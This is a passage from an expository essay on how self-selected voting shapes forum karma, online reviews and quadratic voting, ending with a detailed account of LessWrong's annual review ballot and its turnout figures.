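The dominance of frequent voters would matter little if they had the same tastes as everyone else. The score would then reflect the whole community's preferences even though few people had voted, as in Kaplow and Kominers's first result. *Cura* shows how much a ranking can depend on who votes. The researchers mixed posts from six political communities on Reddit and used a model to predict how different groups would vote on them. The predicted votes of randomly chosen users correlated strongly (0.88) with those of users who favored a liberal community, but had almost no correlation with those of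 users who favored a conservative one. The study did not compare frequent voters with infrequent ones, so it doesn't show how much their tastes differ.

### Posts of broad but mild interest

Another common complaint about karma is that posts that slightly interest nearly everyone outscore posts that matter a great deal to a few specialists. *Improving on the Karma System* makes the related point that the same score means different things depending on how many people read a post.

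Suppose 600 members of a forum open a post about the site's new logo and a tenth of them upvote it, giving it a score of 60. Another 40 open a technical post about soil chemistry, and three-quarters of them upvote it, giving it a score of 30. Self-selection favors the specialists, who are seven and a half times as likely to vote, but their post still gets only half the logo post's score.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the stakes. If each reader of the logo post gains 1 from it, the total gain is 600. If each specialist gains 20, their total is 800 and their post should rank higher. If each specialist gains 10, their total is 400 and the logo post should rank higher. The logo post scores 60 and the specialists' post 30 in both cases. For votes to be proportional to stakes in the first case, each specialist would have to cast two votes, but each can cast only one.

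Defenders of the usual scores can argue that high scores help general readers find posts of general interest, while specialists can search by topic. This is a reasonable defense of karma as a guide to what most people will enjoy. It is weaker when a community uses karma to decide which work was most valuable, because the most valuable work may have few readers.

Forums could instead divide upvotes by the number of people who opened a post. The technical post would then score 75 per cent and the logo post 10 per cent. But the technical post would rank first even if its readers gained only 400 in total, because the percentage does not measure how many people benefited.

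### Online reviews and extreme opinions

Writing a review takes more effort than clicking an arrow, so reviews are a better place to look for the self-selection the objection describes. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller (2020) reports on more than 280 million reviews from 25 major platforms. On most platforms, the ratings clustered at the extremes. An important reason, confirmed by experiments and other evidence, was that people with extreme opinions were more likely to write reviews.

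This supports the claim that people with mild opinions drop out when taking part requires effort, but it does not show that people take part in proportion to how much they care. Suppose that 800 customers are mildly pleased with a product, gaining 1 each, and 100 are angry, losing 5 each. If 2 per cent of the pleased customers and 40 per cent of the angry ones write reviews, the product gets 16 favorable reviews and 40 hostile ones. The angry customers care five times as much but are 20 times as likely to write, so the product looks bad even though its customers gained more in total than they lost.

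Schoenmueller reports that this self-selection makes reviews less informative. A summary of the research from Columbia Business School advises shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings, because the number seems to reflect consumers' preferences better. A karma score is closer to a count than to an average, especially where most votes are positive. In the *Cura* data, 74 per cent of votes were upvotes. Karma may therefore avoid some of the problems with average ratings, although it depends more on how many people saw the post.

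### What a missing vote can mean

A missing vote on a forum has at least four possible explanations other than indifference, which is the one the case for optional voting relies on.

| Why the reader did not vote | What the reader might have at stake |
|---|---|
| Never saw the post | Anything from nothing to a great deal |
| Saw the headline but did not read the post | Probably little, though the reader could be mistaken |
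| Read the post but was unsure what to think | Possibly a great deal |
| Read the post and was indifferent | Nothing |
| Thought the score was already about right | Possibly a great deal |

Many readers never see a post because of where it appears on the page. In the study by Glenski and colleagues, people were about four times as likely to interact with the post at the top of a list as with the tenth. Activity fell sharply after the twenty-fifth post, where Reddit's first page normally ended. A post that starts low on the list may get few votes because few people saw it.

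Many people who do see a post read only its headline. In the same study, 84 per cent of participants opened something on fewer than half of the pages they loaded. They may have judged correctly that the other posts were not worth reading. But people often cannot tell how useful an article is until they read it, so a post with a dull headline can lose the votes of people who would have valued it highly.

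Readers are especially likely to be unsure about technical subjects, where most of them cannot tell whether the author is right. If the unsure readers abstain, the people who still vote may know more, or may just be more confident.

Voters in an election usually cannot see the count before they vote, but readers of a post can see its score and may not vote if they are satisfied with it. Suppose that 90 readers think a post deserves a score of 40 and 10 think it deserves 100. Both groups upvote it until it reaches 40. After that, the 10 try to push it higher, and any of the 90 who visit later can push it back down. If enough people keep visiting, the score stays near 40 however strongly the 10 feel. The 90 may rarely vote once the score has settled, but they are not indifferent, and they would vote again if it moved far from 40.

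Forum operators could learn more about nonvoters by recording which posts people opened and offering a "no opinion" button. People can open a post without reading it, though, and readers who have no opinion have little reason to press the button. The operators would know more about who had the chance to vote but would still have to guess why most of them did not.

### When voters follow the score

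Readers can also go along with a visible score, which researchers call herding. Wachs and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and others on a social news site, in which a single fake upvote raised the final ratings by 25 per cent. *Analyzing behavioral trends in community driven discussion platforms like Reddit* (2018) summarizes an experiment on Reddit in which random upvotes raised the final scores of posts but not of comments, while random downvotes lowered the scores of both.

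An early vote can affect the result by changing what later readers think of the post or by moving it up the list so that more people see it. On Stack Overflow, votes affect how prominently the site displays a question, and Wachs and colleagues found that their extra upvotes made other users more likely to answer. Extra attention can therefore turn a small early lead into a large one even if nobody copies anyone else's opinion.

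Herding matters here because people with weak opinions may be the most willing to follow others. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025) provide a way to calculate the effect in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*. In their model, people rate an item one after another on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person sees the average so far and gives a rating of

λ × current average + (1 − λ) × own opinion

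where λ measures how much the person follows others. If λ is unrelated to people's opinions, early mistakes fade and the average eventually reaches the level it would have reached if everyone had rated independently. If the two are related, the average settles in the wrong place, however many people take part.

Suppose that 90 per cent of raters mildly like an item and would give it 0.6 on their own, while 10 per cent strongly dislike it and would give it 0. The average of their independent opinions is 0.54. Now let the mild raters put nine-tenths of the weight on the current average, while the others ignore it. At the level where the average stops changing, it must equal the average of the new ratings:

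average = 0.9 × (0.9 × average + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.1 × 0

This gives an average of about 0.28. The committed tenth has almost halved the rating, even though everyone voted and each vote had the same weight. The minority has this influence because its members refuse to follow others, and its influence would be just as large if they had little at stake.

Karma is a running total, not an average, so these figures do not apply to it directly. The model also takes λ as given, and nobody has shown that mild voters on forums follow the score this closely. Some readers instead vote against a score they think is too high. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that a post's high score may by itself attract more upvotes, but with less confidence about LessWrong because the site has so many contrarians.

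Kontalexi and colleagues also show that a rating can settle at either of two very different levels when opinions are polarized and people's willingness to follow the average depends on how far it is from their own view. The first few raters can then determine which level it reaches. Few Reddit users are in a position to cast those early votes. The users whom Glenski and colleagues observed changed the order of posts on only 3 per cent of the pages they loaded, and about two-thirds of those changes put the newest posts first.

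## What quadratic voting does when people may skip items

When people can skip a quadratic vote, strong feelings can count twice, because people who care more are more likely to take part and also buy more votes when they do. The main theory of quadratic voting accounts only for how many votes people buy. Kaplow and Kominers worked out what happens when turnout also depends on stakes.

### Why total votes rise with the cube of the stake

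Suppose that people vote only to change the result. Someone with a stake of B, who thinks each vote has a chance P of being pivotal, does best to buy PB/2 votes. These bring an expected benefit of PB × PB/2, or P²B²/2, and cost (PB/2)², or P²B²/4. The gain from taking part is the difference:

P²B²/2 − P²B²/4 = P²B²/4

Under the one-vote rule, where the vote is free, the gain from voting is PB. Doubling a person's stake therefore doubles the gain under this rule but quadruples it under quadratic voting.

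Voting also takes time and effort, and people abstain when that burden outweighs the gain. Suppose that one unit of stake is worth $100, that each vote has a 1 in 50 chance of being pivotal, and that the burden of voting is spread evenly across people from $0 to $200.

| | Stake of $100 | Stake of $500 | Stake of $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from voting under the one-vote rule | $2 | $10 | $24 |
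| Share who vote | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Votes each participant buys under quadratic voting | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Gain from taking part, after paying for votes | $1 | $25 | $144 |
| Share who take part | 0.5% | 12.5% | 72% |

Under quadratic voting, a person's chance of taking part rises with the square of their stake, and their expected number of votes rises with the cube. A person with five times the stake is 25 times as likely to take part and buys five times as many votes, so their expected number of votes is 125 times as large. Compared with the one-vote rule, quadratic voting gives people less reason to take part unless a vote is worth more than $4 to them.

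In a community of 10,000 with the usual proportions, the majority would cast about 90 votes under the one-vote rule. The minority would cast about 120 if each member had a stake of 12 units and about 50 if each had a stake of 5, in line with the total stakes. Under quadratic voting, the majority would cast about 45 votes, while the minority would cast 8,640 with stakes of 12 or 625 with stakes of 5.

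The next table compares the one-vote rule and quadratic voting with and without abstention. It scales every result so that the majority's total is 90.

| Rule | Minority's total if each has a stake of 12 | Minority's total if each has a stake of 5 | Winner | Stake above which the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, everyone votes | 10 | 10 | Majority both times | No stake is enough |
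| One vote, voting optional | 120 | 50 | Minority at 12, majority at 5 | 9 |
| Quadratic, everyone takes part | 120 | 50 | Minority at 12, majority at 5 | 9 |
| Quadratic, taking part optional | 17,280 | 1,250 | Minority both times | About 2.1 |

When each minority member has a stake of 5, the minority's total stake is 50 and the majority's is 90, yet the minority wins an optional quadratic vote by 1,250 to 90. It would win with any stake per member above the cube root of 9, or about 2.1. At that threshold, its total stake is less than a quarter of the majority's.

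These figures assume that a vote is equally likely to be pivotal on either side. Lalley and Weyl showed that this is not exactly true of quadratic voting even when everyone takes part. With optional voting, the underdog effect should narrow the margin without changing which side is ahead, as it does under the one-vote rule. The totals are also averages, so luck could decide the result in a small community.

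Changing the price of votes would not solve the problem. If V votes cost V^a, total votes grow in proportion to the stake raised to the power (a + 1)/(a − 1). That power is 3 for a squared cost and 2 for a cubic one, and it approaches 1 only when the cost becomes so steep that every voter buys about one vote. In this model, the one-vote rule works best because turnout already makes total votes proportional to stakes.

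### Why the cube may not appear in practice

Kaplow and Kominers call their result "interesting but not practically important", because it depends on people voting only to change the outcome. That motive is already weak in a large election, and quadratic voting weakens it further. If a voter has a stake of $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal, quadratic voting cuts the gain from voting from a cent to one four-hundredth of a cent, so people who turn out must have other reasons for voting.

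If those reasons have nothing to do with stakes, quadratic voting works much better. Suppose a tenth of each side in the community of 100 takes part, and each participant buys votes in proportion to their stake. The majority then casts 9 votes to the minority's 12 when the minority's stake is 12, and 9 to 5 when it is 5, so the side with more at stake wins both times. The one-vote rule gives 9 to 1 in both cases. Kaplow and Kominers note the irony that quadratic voting, which assumes self-interested voters, needs people to turn out for reasons other than self-interest to work as intended in a large election.

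The more closely turnout already reflects stakes, the more likely quadratic voting is to overcorrect. In the earlier case where turnout only doubles when the stake quadruples, the majority wins under the one-vote rule whether the minority's stake is 12 or 5. Under quadratic voting, for every 90 votes from the majority, the minority casts 416 at a stake of 12 and 112 at a stake of 5, so the minority wins both times. The one-vote rule therefore gives the wrong result at a stake of 12, and quadratic voting does so at a stake of 5.

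People might also refuse to buy votes as the theory recommends. Kaplow and Kominers expect many to round a tiny purchase up to one vote, and argue that even a modest number of such voters could drown out everyone else. They imagine a million voters, a quarter of whom each pay a dollar for one vote. Even if the other 750,000 followed the theory, the 250,000 whole votes would make a tie so unlikely that someone with a stake of $10,000 should buy only about 0.04 of a vote. Together the 750,000 would cast about 30,000 votes and have little influence on the result.

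Some people would probably spend more on questions they cared about more. But they might increase their spending, rather than their votes, in proportion to how much they care, paying $100 instead of $10 when they care ten times as much. That buys only 3.2 times as many votes. If everyone in the community of 100 did this, the minority with a stake of 12 would cast 35 votes for every 90 from the majority, and would lose.

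Quadratic voting may also change who turns out. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that working out how many votes to buy could give people "QV headaches", and that paying to vote could spoil the feeling of having done one's duty. Lower turnout would change the result if these burdens discouraged one side more than the other, but Kaplow and Kominers had no evidence on whether they would.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, is more optimistic. He agrees that turnout under the one-vote rule could match stakes only if almost nobody voted in large elections, so he considers why many people do vote. They may overestimate their chance of changing the result or enjoy expressing a preference. Weyl assumes that these differences between people are unrelated to their stakes. If one side has more at stake on average, quadratic voting still reaches the utilitarian outcome in large populations,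 often faster than when everyone calculates correctly. Voters who overestimate their influence buy more votes, which makes it harder for one extremist to overturn the result.

When the two sides are evenly balanced on average, some inefficiency remains. On the scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores one half, it approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²))

where s is the standard deviation of people's misjudgments, measured relative to their average. If stakes follow a bell curve, the one-vote rule scores about 0.10. By this formula, quadratic voting would do equally badly only if s were about 0.75. Weyl derives these results by approximation and does not prove them fully, but puts his confidence in them at 90 per cent or more.

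Weyl's model leaves out the kind of misjudgment people make when they round up to one vote. Someone who should buy 0.005 votes buys 200 times that number, while someone with ten times the stake, who should buy 0.05, buys only 20 times that number. The error is therefore largest among people who care least. Weyl acknowledges that misjudgments related to people's stakes would probably cause lasting inefficiency, but considers them unrealistic.

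### Skipping items when votes cost credits

With a fixed budget of voice credits, skipping an item frees credits for other items, which favors people with few concerns. Suppose everyone has 100 credits. A member who cares mildly about one item and not at all about the rest can cast 10 votes on it. A member who cares strongly and equally about four items, including that one, spends 25 credits on each and casts 5 votes on each. The first member has twice as much influence on the item they both care about, even if the second has 12 times as much at stake in it.

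In the community of 100, if the 90 in the majority care only about this proposal and the 10 in the minority have three other equally strong concerns, the majority wins by 900 votes to 50, whether each minority member's stake is 12 or 5. An indifferent person still does no harm, because they have no reason to spend credits on the proposal, but someone with a mild preference and nothing else to spend credits on can do a lot of harm.

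Optional turnout can correct this if people decide whether to fill in the ballot as a whole. The mild member's ballot brings an expected gain of 10 × 1 × P, or 10P. The other member's brings 5 × 12 × P on each of four items, or 240P in total. If turnout is proportional to the gain, the second member is 24 times as likely to take part but casts half as many votes on the shared item. Their expected vote total there is therefore 12 times as large, the same as the ratio of their stakes. The same holds for any set of stakes, because the budget removes differences in how much people care overall and turnout restores them.

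The cube is therefore a problem for votes bought with money, not for credits that expire at the end of the ballot. But the correction assumes that people take part only to influence results, which Kaplow and Kominers doubt for good reason. It also fails if each item requires separate effort, such as reading a long proposal.

A limited budget makes people skip items even when voting takes no effort. Georgescu and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which a budget of one credit turns quadratic voting into a single vote on an item of each person's choice. If the 90 cared twice as much about some other proposal, they would all vote there, and the 10 would win this one 10 to 0, however small their stake in it.

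The effect was large in Casella and Sanchez's California experiment. When respondents in the quadratic sample had one vote on each of the four proposals and could abstain, they used about 89 per cent of their votes. On the simplified quadratic ballot, they voted on fewer than half of the proposals on average. Forty per cent voted on one proposal, 35 per cent on two, 16 per cent on three and 9 per cent on all four. Most of those who skipped any given proposal had told the researchers which side they were on, so skipping it did not mean they were indifferent.

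Adding an ordinary vote on each proposal would count these people too, and it improved the results in Casella and Sanchez's simulations. The share of runs in which a minority won at least one proposal fell from 30 to 19 per cent. Welfare fell in 18 per cent of the runs with a minority win, down from 31 per cent. Average welfare hardly changed, which suggests that many of the lost minority wins had brought little benefit.

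Letting people save unspent credits, as Quarfoot and colleagues suggested, would remove the temptation to spend them on items they hardly care about. Georgescu and colleagues describe a proposal by Posner and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos to give citizens equal budgets to spread over a series of referendums.

But saved credits behave much like money, so the gain from voting on one question is again P²B²/4, measured in credits. The cube can return if each ballot takes effort. Saving also gives people who skip several ballots more influence when they come back. Someone who receives 100 credits a year and skips three years can spend 400 in the fourth, which buys 20 votes instead of 10. This is fair if the first three ballots mattered less to them, but not if they were ill or never heard about the votes.

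Even when votes cost money, people may behave as if they had a fixed budget. Kaplow and Kominers suspect that a voter facing a long ballot would set aside perhaps $10 or $50 for all of it and spend nothing on most items. Voters who worked down the list without going back to adjust earlier choices would underspend most on items near the end. Voters would still tend to spend more on more important items, but they might ignore important questions if the vote did not look close.

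### What quadratic voting can still add

Turnout is a poor measure of stakes in a small group because chance has a large effect on who shows up. If 10 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority vote in the community of 100, in proportion to their stakes of 1 and 5, the average result under the one-vote rule is 9 to 5. But the minority still wins about 11 per cent of the time, even though it has less at stake in total. A quadratic vote in which all 100 members take part does not depend on who happens to show up. A club could hold one at a meeting that everyone already attends.

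Small groups have a different problem because members often know how strongly others feel. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a nearly indifferent voter who knows that another voter has a very strong preference, and who buys no votes because changing the result would cost too much. This does little harm when only one person is discouraged. But if all 90 members of a mild majority reason this way, the minority can win at little cost even though it has less at stake overall.

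Quadratic voting can also distinguish voters who care a lot from voters who care a little. This matters most where a vote takes one click and turnout is a poor measure of how much people care. The cube is also less of a danger there, since turnout cannot rise much with the stake if nearly everyone votes anyway. The case for quadratic voting is therefore strongest where voting is almost effortless and everyone has had a chance to see the item.

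Quadratic voting does not help, however, when people use their own opinion as a clue to how many others agree. In Krishna and Morgan's example, A wins under the one-vote rule with optional voting if it has more than two-thirds support, when it should need more than 80 per cent.

Weyl conjectures a formula for quadratic voting under this kind of uncertainty, and in this example it gives the same threshold of two-thirds, even if everyone takes part. B's supporters again buy fewer votes than they should because, when most people favor A, they think a close result is less likely than A's supporters do. Both rules still do much better here than compulsory voting with one vote each, under which A would win with any share over half. On the scale where a coin toss scores one half, both rules score about 0.03 and compulsory voting scores about 0.13. In all of Weyl's examples, quadratic voting scores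 0.05 or less.

### Voters who share a goal but differ in knowledge

Some decisions are more about which option will work than about whose interests should prevail. For example, everyone on a committee may want the safer of two designs, but some members know more about engineering. The best rule would then give more weight to the members who know more, rather than to those who feel more strongly.

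Optional voting shifts some influence to better-informed people even without prices on votes. *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a goal but had information of different quality. The poorly informed participants abstained, as theory predicts.

Quadratic voting could go further by letting well-informed people cast extra votes. Weyl expects it to pool information significantly better than the one-vote rule in almost any large population whose members know more than a simple hint for one side or the other. People can buy more votes when they are more certain. But Weyl also notes that people who must pay for their votes may leave others to pay for a decision that benefits everyone.

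*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows that this difficulty can make quadratic voting worse than selling votes at a flat price. In its model, people buy whole votes, and everyone benefits if the group chooses the better option. Suppose two people would each gain $10 from the right choice. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and the first vote costs $1.

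If only the less informed person buys a vote, the group is right 60 per cent of the time. The better-informed person could outvote the other by buying two votes, which would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, for an expected gain of $3. At a flat price, two votes cost $2, so the purchase is worthwhile. Under quadratic voting they cost $4, so the better-informed person buys none and the less informed person decides. Both pricing rules also allow a better equilibrium in which only the better-informed person votes, but quadratic pricing adds the risk of ending up in the worse one.

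This example depends on how the group settles ties. Benhaim and colleagues assume in their main model that a tie leads to the wrong choice. If a coin toss settles it instead, the better-informed person can buy one vote for $1 and raise the group's chance of being right from 60 to 75 per cent, a gain worth $1.50. The less informed person then does better to withdraw, and the bad equilibrium disappears under both prices. Benhaim and colleagues' own conditions for an equilibrium with two voters imply that the disadvantage does not survive a coin toss, although they say it does. It can survive if ties are more likely to produce the wrong choice.

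The analysis of three voters shows when extra votes could be useful. It expresses each person's accuracy as odds, so someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The best-informed person should decide alone only if their odds exceed the product of the other two people's odds. With accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, the expert's odds are 9 and the product of the others' is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The expert alone is right 90 per cent of the time, but a majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time. With accuracies of 70, 65 and 65 per cent, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time, more often than any one member, so neither flat nor quadratic pricing can improve on one vote each.

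In large groups, charging for votes discourages people from contributing what they know. Once enough others have voted, one more vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that it isn't worth its price. Most people abstain, and the group loses their information. If everyone casts one vote instead, and each person is independently right noticeably more than half the time, the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty as the group grows. This comparison favors the one-vote rule partly because that rule requires everyone to vote, while quadratic voting lets people abstain. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* concludes that the best rule depends on how stakes and knowledge are distributed.

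Laboratory evidence gives some support to continuous voting, in which people choose the weight of their votes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2025) compared it with majority voting in *Ballot Richness and Information Aggregation*. Groups whose members had information of different quality did better on average with continuous voting, but by less than theory predicted. Moderately informed participants overestimated the importance of their own votes.

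## Ranking forum posts: the LessWrong annual review

Since January 2020, members of LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, have voted each winter on which of the site's posts deserve lasting attention. They use a ballot based on quadratic voting and consider each post one to two years after it appeared, when the initial excitement has faded. LessWrong likens the review to peer review. It has published results for seven rounds, covering posts written from 2018 to 2024.

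### Karma and strong votes

LessWrong readers can ordinarily give a post a normal or a strong vote, up or down. Before the site introduced this choice in June 2018, everyone had to vote at full strength. The weight of a strong vote depends on the voter's karma. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), each extra point of weight takes about twice as much karma as the one before. Members soon reach a weight of about 6, most long-standing members have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14.

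The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible, borrowed this system. A user named Henry started a debate about it there. His normal votes were worth 2 points and his strong votes 6, while a strong vote from someone with 10 to 100 karma was worth 2. Henry worried about groupthink, because people who write what the community already believes earn karma and so gain more power over what others see. Defenders replied that people with high karma usually judge posts well, and that their extra weight makes the forum easier to moderate.

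Strong votes let readers show how much they care, but they don't use up a limited budget. One participant in the debate pointed out that a user with little karma can outweigh a veteran just by using strong votes more often. They also described a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Its score is 18 − 24 = −6, low enough for the site to hide it, although three-quarters of the voters liked it. The nine upvoters might care as much as the three downvoters but not have thought a strong vote was necessary. The participant suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding whether to hide something. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would stay visible with a score of 5.

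The LessWrong team considered using karma to choose the best posts of 2018 but decided against it. In a comment under *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, a team member said the main reason was that karma did not let individuals express enough variation in their judgments. Another added, under *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020), that karma comes largely from people who are slightly bored at work. Exciting posts tend to get more upvotes, and controversial ones more comments. The team hoped that having people compare posts on a ballot would make them think about which posts had been valuable.

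### The 2019 proposal and its critics

Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, proposed the quadratic ballot in December 2019. About 500 users with at least 1,000 karma would have two weeks to vote on about 75 nominated posts. Each would have 500 points to spend. The nth vote on a post would cost n points, whether positive or negative, so a voter could cast up to 31 votes on one post for 496 points, or three on each of 75 posts for 450. The winners, perhaps 25 to 30 posts, would go into a book.

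Jameson Quinn, who had written a guide to voting theory for the site, was skeptical of the plan. He argued that the mathematical case for quadratic voting assumes people vote strategically as individuals. He thought people mostly vote strategically when a community has factions, and that factions coordinate their votes. Quadratic voting resists such coordination no better than other methods, he argued. He was about 70 per cent confident in each step and put the chance that the plan was a bad idea at about 50 per cent. Another commenter replied that some kinds of manipulation were impossible because the organizers had fixed the lists of voters and posts, though members could still trade votes. Quinn later called the review nearly the ideal use for quadratic voting, since the voters were engaged, mathematically minded and not very factional. He also suggested letting people rate posts on an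 ordinary scale, and the team liked the idea.

Another objection was that voters might withhold points from posts that seemed safe. One commenter guessed that about 7,000 votes would guarantee a post a place in the book, after which further votes would achieve nothing. Supporters who expected it to succeed would do better to spend their points elsewhere. If too many did, the post might fail, and those who still voted for it would in effect be using their points so that others could spend theirs on other posts. Pace's plan to publish provisional results halfway through would have made it easier to withhold votes in this way.

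Someone suggested keeping the running totals secret, but the commenter replied that voters would still guess which posts were safe. The commenter proposed using the votes to divide a pool of money and karma among the authors, so that every vote would keep its value. Others expected most members to vote in good faith. The commenter had worried that *Embedded Agency*, an admired series on AI theory, would lose votes because people assumed it was safe, but its opening post, *Embedded Agents*, came first in the vote.

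Many members also could not judge the technical posts on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Pace answered that voters could draw on the judgment of people they trusted, and that if members felt unable to tell whether a post was good, he wanted to respect that. When voting opened, the organizers told people they could skip posts. One commenter suggested giving weak votes to posts one had only skimmed, scaled by how good they seemed and how confident one was in that judgment. Quadratic voting suits this approach because the first vote on a post uses very few points. But under this approach, a small vote can come from either a confident reader who thinks a post is fairly good or an unsure one who thinks it may be excellent.

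### The first vote

In January 2020, 59 of the 430 eligible members voted, according to the results post, *2018 Review* (2020). The median post received votes from 17 people. A change of 10 to 15 points in a post's score could move it about 10 places, so two or three people with moderately strong views could noticeably change the ranking. The organizers trusted a post's position only to within about 10 places.

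One voter used 465 of their 500 points to cast 30 votes against the post *Realism about Rationality*. Under the one-vote rule, they could have lowered its score by only one point. With so few people voting, 30 votes could have moved a mid-ranked post by 20 places or more, based on the organizers' estimate. Commenters wondered whether the software had cast the votes by accident, but the team had capped automatic votes well below this level and was confident they were deliberate.

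The strongest collective reaction was against *Affordance Widths*, which finished with a score of −140. With one vote each, 59 people could not have pushed any post below −59. A team member attributed the score mainly to the author's bad reputation, since people did not want that author in a book representing the site. The team member thought the post's main idea was basically true, though not good enough for the book, and worried that voters were ranking other posts by prestige too. Voters who objected to the author may have had a real stake in the outcome, since the book would affect the community's reputation, but they were voting on reputation rather than on whether the post was useful or true. The team member proposed asking about the two separately in future.

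The first round also had practical problems. For the first half of the voting period, everyone saw the posts in the same order, and the results post estimates that 15 to 30 per cent more people voted on those near the top. The software also mistakenly made the first negative vote on each post free, which led eighteen people to exceed their budgets. The team weakened each of those people's negative votes by one and discarded one ballot that used 10,000 points.

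### The effort of filling in a ballot

Pace estimated that voting on 75 posts would take him about 20 minutes, or 16 seconds per post. His colleague Raymond Arnold, who writes on the site as Raemon, found that voting took two hours of hard work and feared that most people would find the system too complicated. Quarfoot and colleagues measured the extra half-minute on a ballot of ten familiar policies, whereas a LessWrong voter had to remember or reread dozens of long essays.

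To reduce the work, the team had voters start by rating posts as No, Neutral, Good, Important or Crucial. The software converted these ratings into quadratic votes, using about 80 to 90 per cent of the budget for people who rated many posts. Voters could stop there or adjust the number of votes for each post. The interface did not show whether a voter had deliberately left a post at neutral or had not looked at it yet, which one voter found tiresome.

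How a ballot displays the budget can also affect how easy it is to use. Wellings (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, describes an experiment comparing voting pages with different ways to assign points and track how many remained. The experiment used cumulative voting for simplicity, but Wellings expects its findings to carry over to quadratic voting if voters get additional explanation. Quadratic voters also have to work out how many points they need, because each extra vote for the same option takes more points than the last.

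By January 2022, the team was considering dropping the detailed quadratic ballot. Members had been using a simpler version with seven buttons, which hid their spending. *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?* (2022) reports that most had spent far less than their 500 points. Raemon, who wrote the post, liked the result because the votes seemed to show how good people thought each post was, while the previous year's had seemed more like arbitrary numbers chosen to produce a ranking. One member still wanted the quadratic version, arguing that people who would not use a new voting system even on LessWrong could hardly recommend it elsewhere.

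The Effective Altruism Forum used a similar process to review its first decade of writing. Members nominated 592 posts, and a post needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. The forum told voters to sort posts into seven categories, from a very strong downvote to a very strong upvote, and then adjust the numbers with quadratic voting. Some readers found the preset strengths of 1, 4 and 9 confusing. These were numbers of votes, but because they are squares, they looked like the points needed to cast one, two and three votes.

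### The later rules

*The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) describes the simpler form. Members cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and every post with at least two positive votes moves on to a four-week phase in which members write and discuss reviews. Posts with at least one review enter the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. Raemon asked members to spend about half an hour on nominations, write several short reviews and vote on at least six posts in the final.

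| What the voter thinks of the post | Votes | Cost in points | Most posts a voter can rate this way with 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Quite important | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| A crucial piece of intellectual progress | 9 | 45 | 11 |

If a voter uses more than 500 points, the software scales down all of their votes. But someone who votes on 11 posts or fewer can give each one the maximum of 9 without reaching the limit. That person can support one post strongly without giving up anything elsewhere, so the ballot works like an ordinary rating scale. The rule that stronger votes use disproportionately more points therefore affects only people who vote on many posts. It limits the power of prolific voters, who can dominate karma, but does little to stop occasional voters from exaggerating.

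### What the turnout figures show

The most recent completed round, which ended in February 2026, covered the 4,826 posts that LessWrong members wrote in 2024. Members nominated 671 of them, and 196 reached the final stage with at least one review and a positive total. The site set aside space for the top 50. Of the 363 people who voted, 135 cast six or more votes.

| Year the posts appeared | Posts in the final vote | People who voted | People who cast at least six votes |
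|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 75 | 59 | Not reported |
| 2019 | 116 | 88 | Not reported |
| 2020 | 121 | 211 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 209 | 408 | 161 |
| 2024 | 196 | 363 | 135 |

Eligibility changed between rounds, so the rise in turnout does not show that members became keener to vote. Only members with 1,000 karma could vote in the first round. By the 2020 round, *2020 Review* (2022) invited everyone who had registered before 2020.

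Most voters skipped most posts. In the first round, people left about 71 per cent of the possible votes at neutral. In the 2020 round, 211 people cast 2,877 votes on 121 posts, about 11 per cent of the possible votes. In the 2024 round, 63 per cent of voters rated five posts or fewer out of 196. Under the rules Raemon described, rating so few posts could not have used up their points, so they must have stopped for another reason.

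This fits the argument that people with little interest in an item tend not to vote on it. The review takes much more effort than karma voting, so it should filter out casual voters better. A post reaches the final vote only if somebody cares enough to write about it, and just 94 people wrote reviews in the 2024 round. A single enthusiast can therefore help a neglected post reach the final vote, though it still needs other people's votes to do well.

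However, the figures do not show whether people skipped a post out of indifference. One member found the thought of reading 75 posts intimidating. Others no longer remembered the posts well enough to judge them. In the comments on *2019 Review Voting Results* (2021), two members said they had left many alignment posts at zero because they could not evaluate them.

One commenter suggested averaging the votes instead of adding them up, so that people who skipped a post would not hold down its score. Another found that AI posts had received about as many nonzero votes as other posts, and that ranking by the average gave almost the same order as ranking by the total. In that round, at least, abstention does not seem to have hurt difficult subjects much. But neither method can show how the people who abstained would have voted if they had understood the posts.

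### Whether the ranking differs from karma

The review ranks posts noticeably differently from karma. In the first round, a commenter calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its review score. Leaving out *Affordance Widths* raised it to 0.425. Scores tended to rise with karma up to about 150, but the relationship was much less clear above that. This may be because posts with high karma attract more readers and more upvotes regardless of their lasting value. Another possible reason is that many of these posts dated from before June 2018, when everyone had to vote at full strength.

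The organizers again found little correlation between the review's ranking and karma in the 2019 round. They took this as a sign that the review was worth the trouble, since it would add little if it reproduced the karma ranking. But a ranking produced largely by chance would also correlate little with karma, and with so few voters per post, chance probably had some effect. The final vote also included only posts that had passed nomination, and if most of them had fairly high karma, that alone would weaken the correlation.

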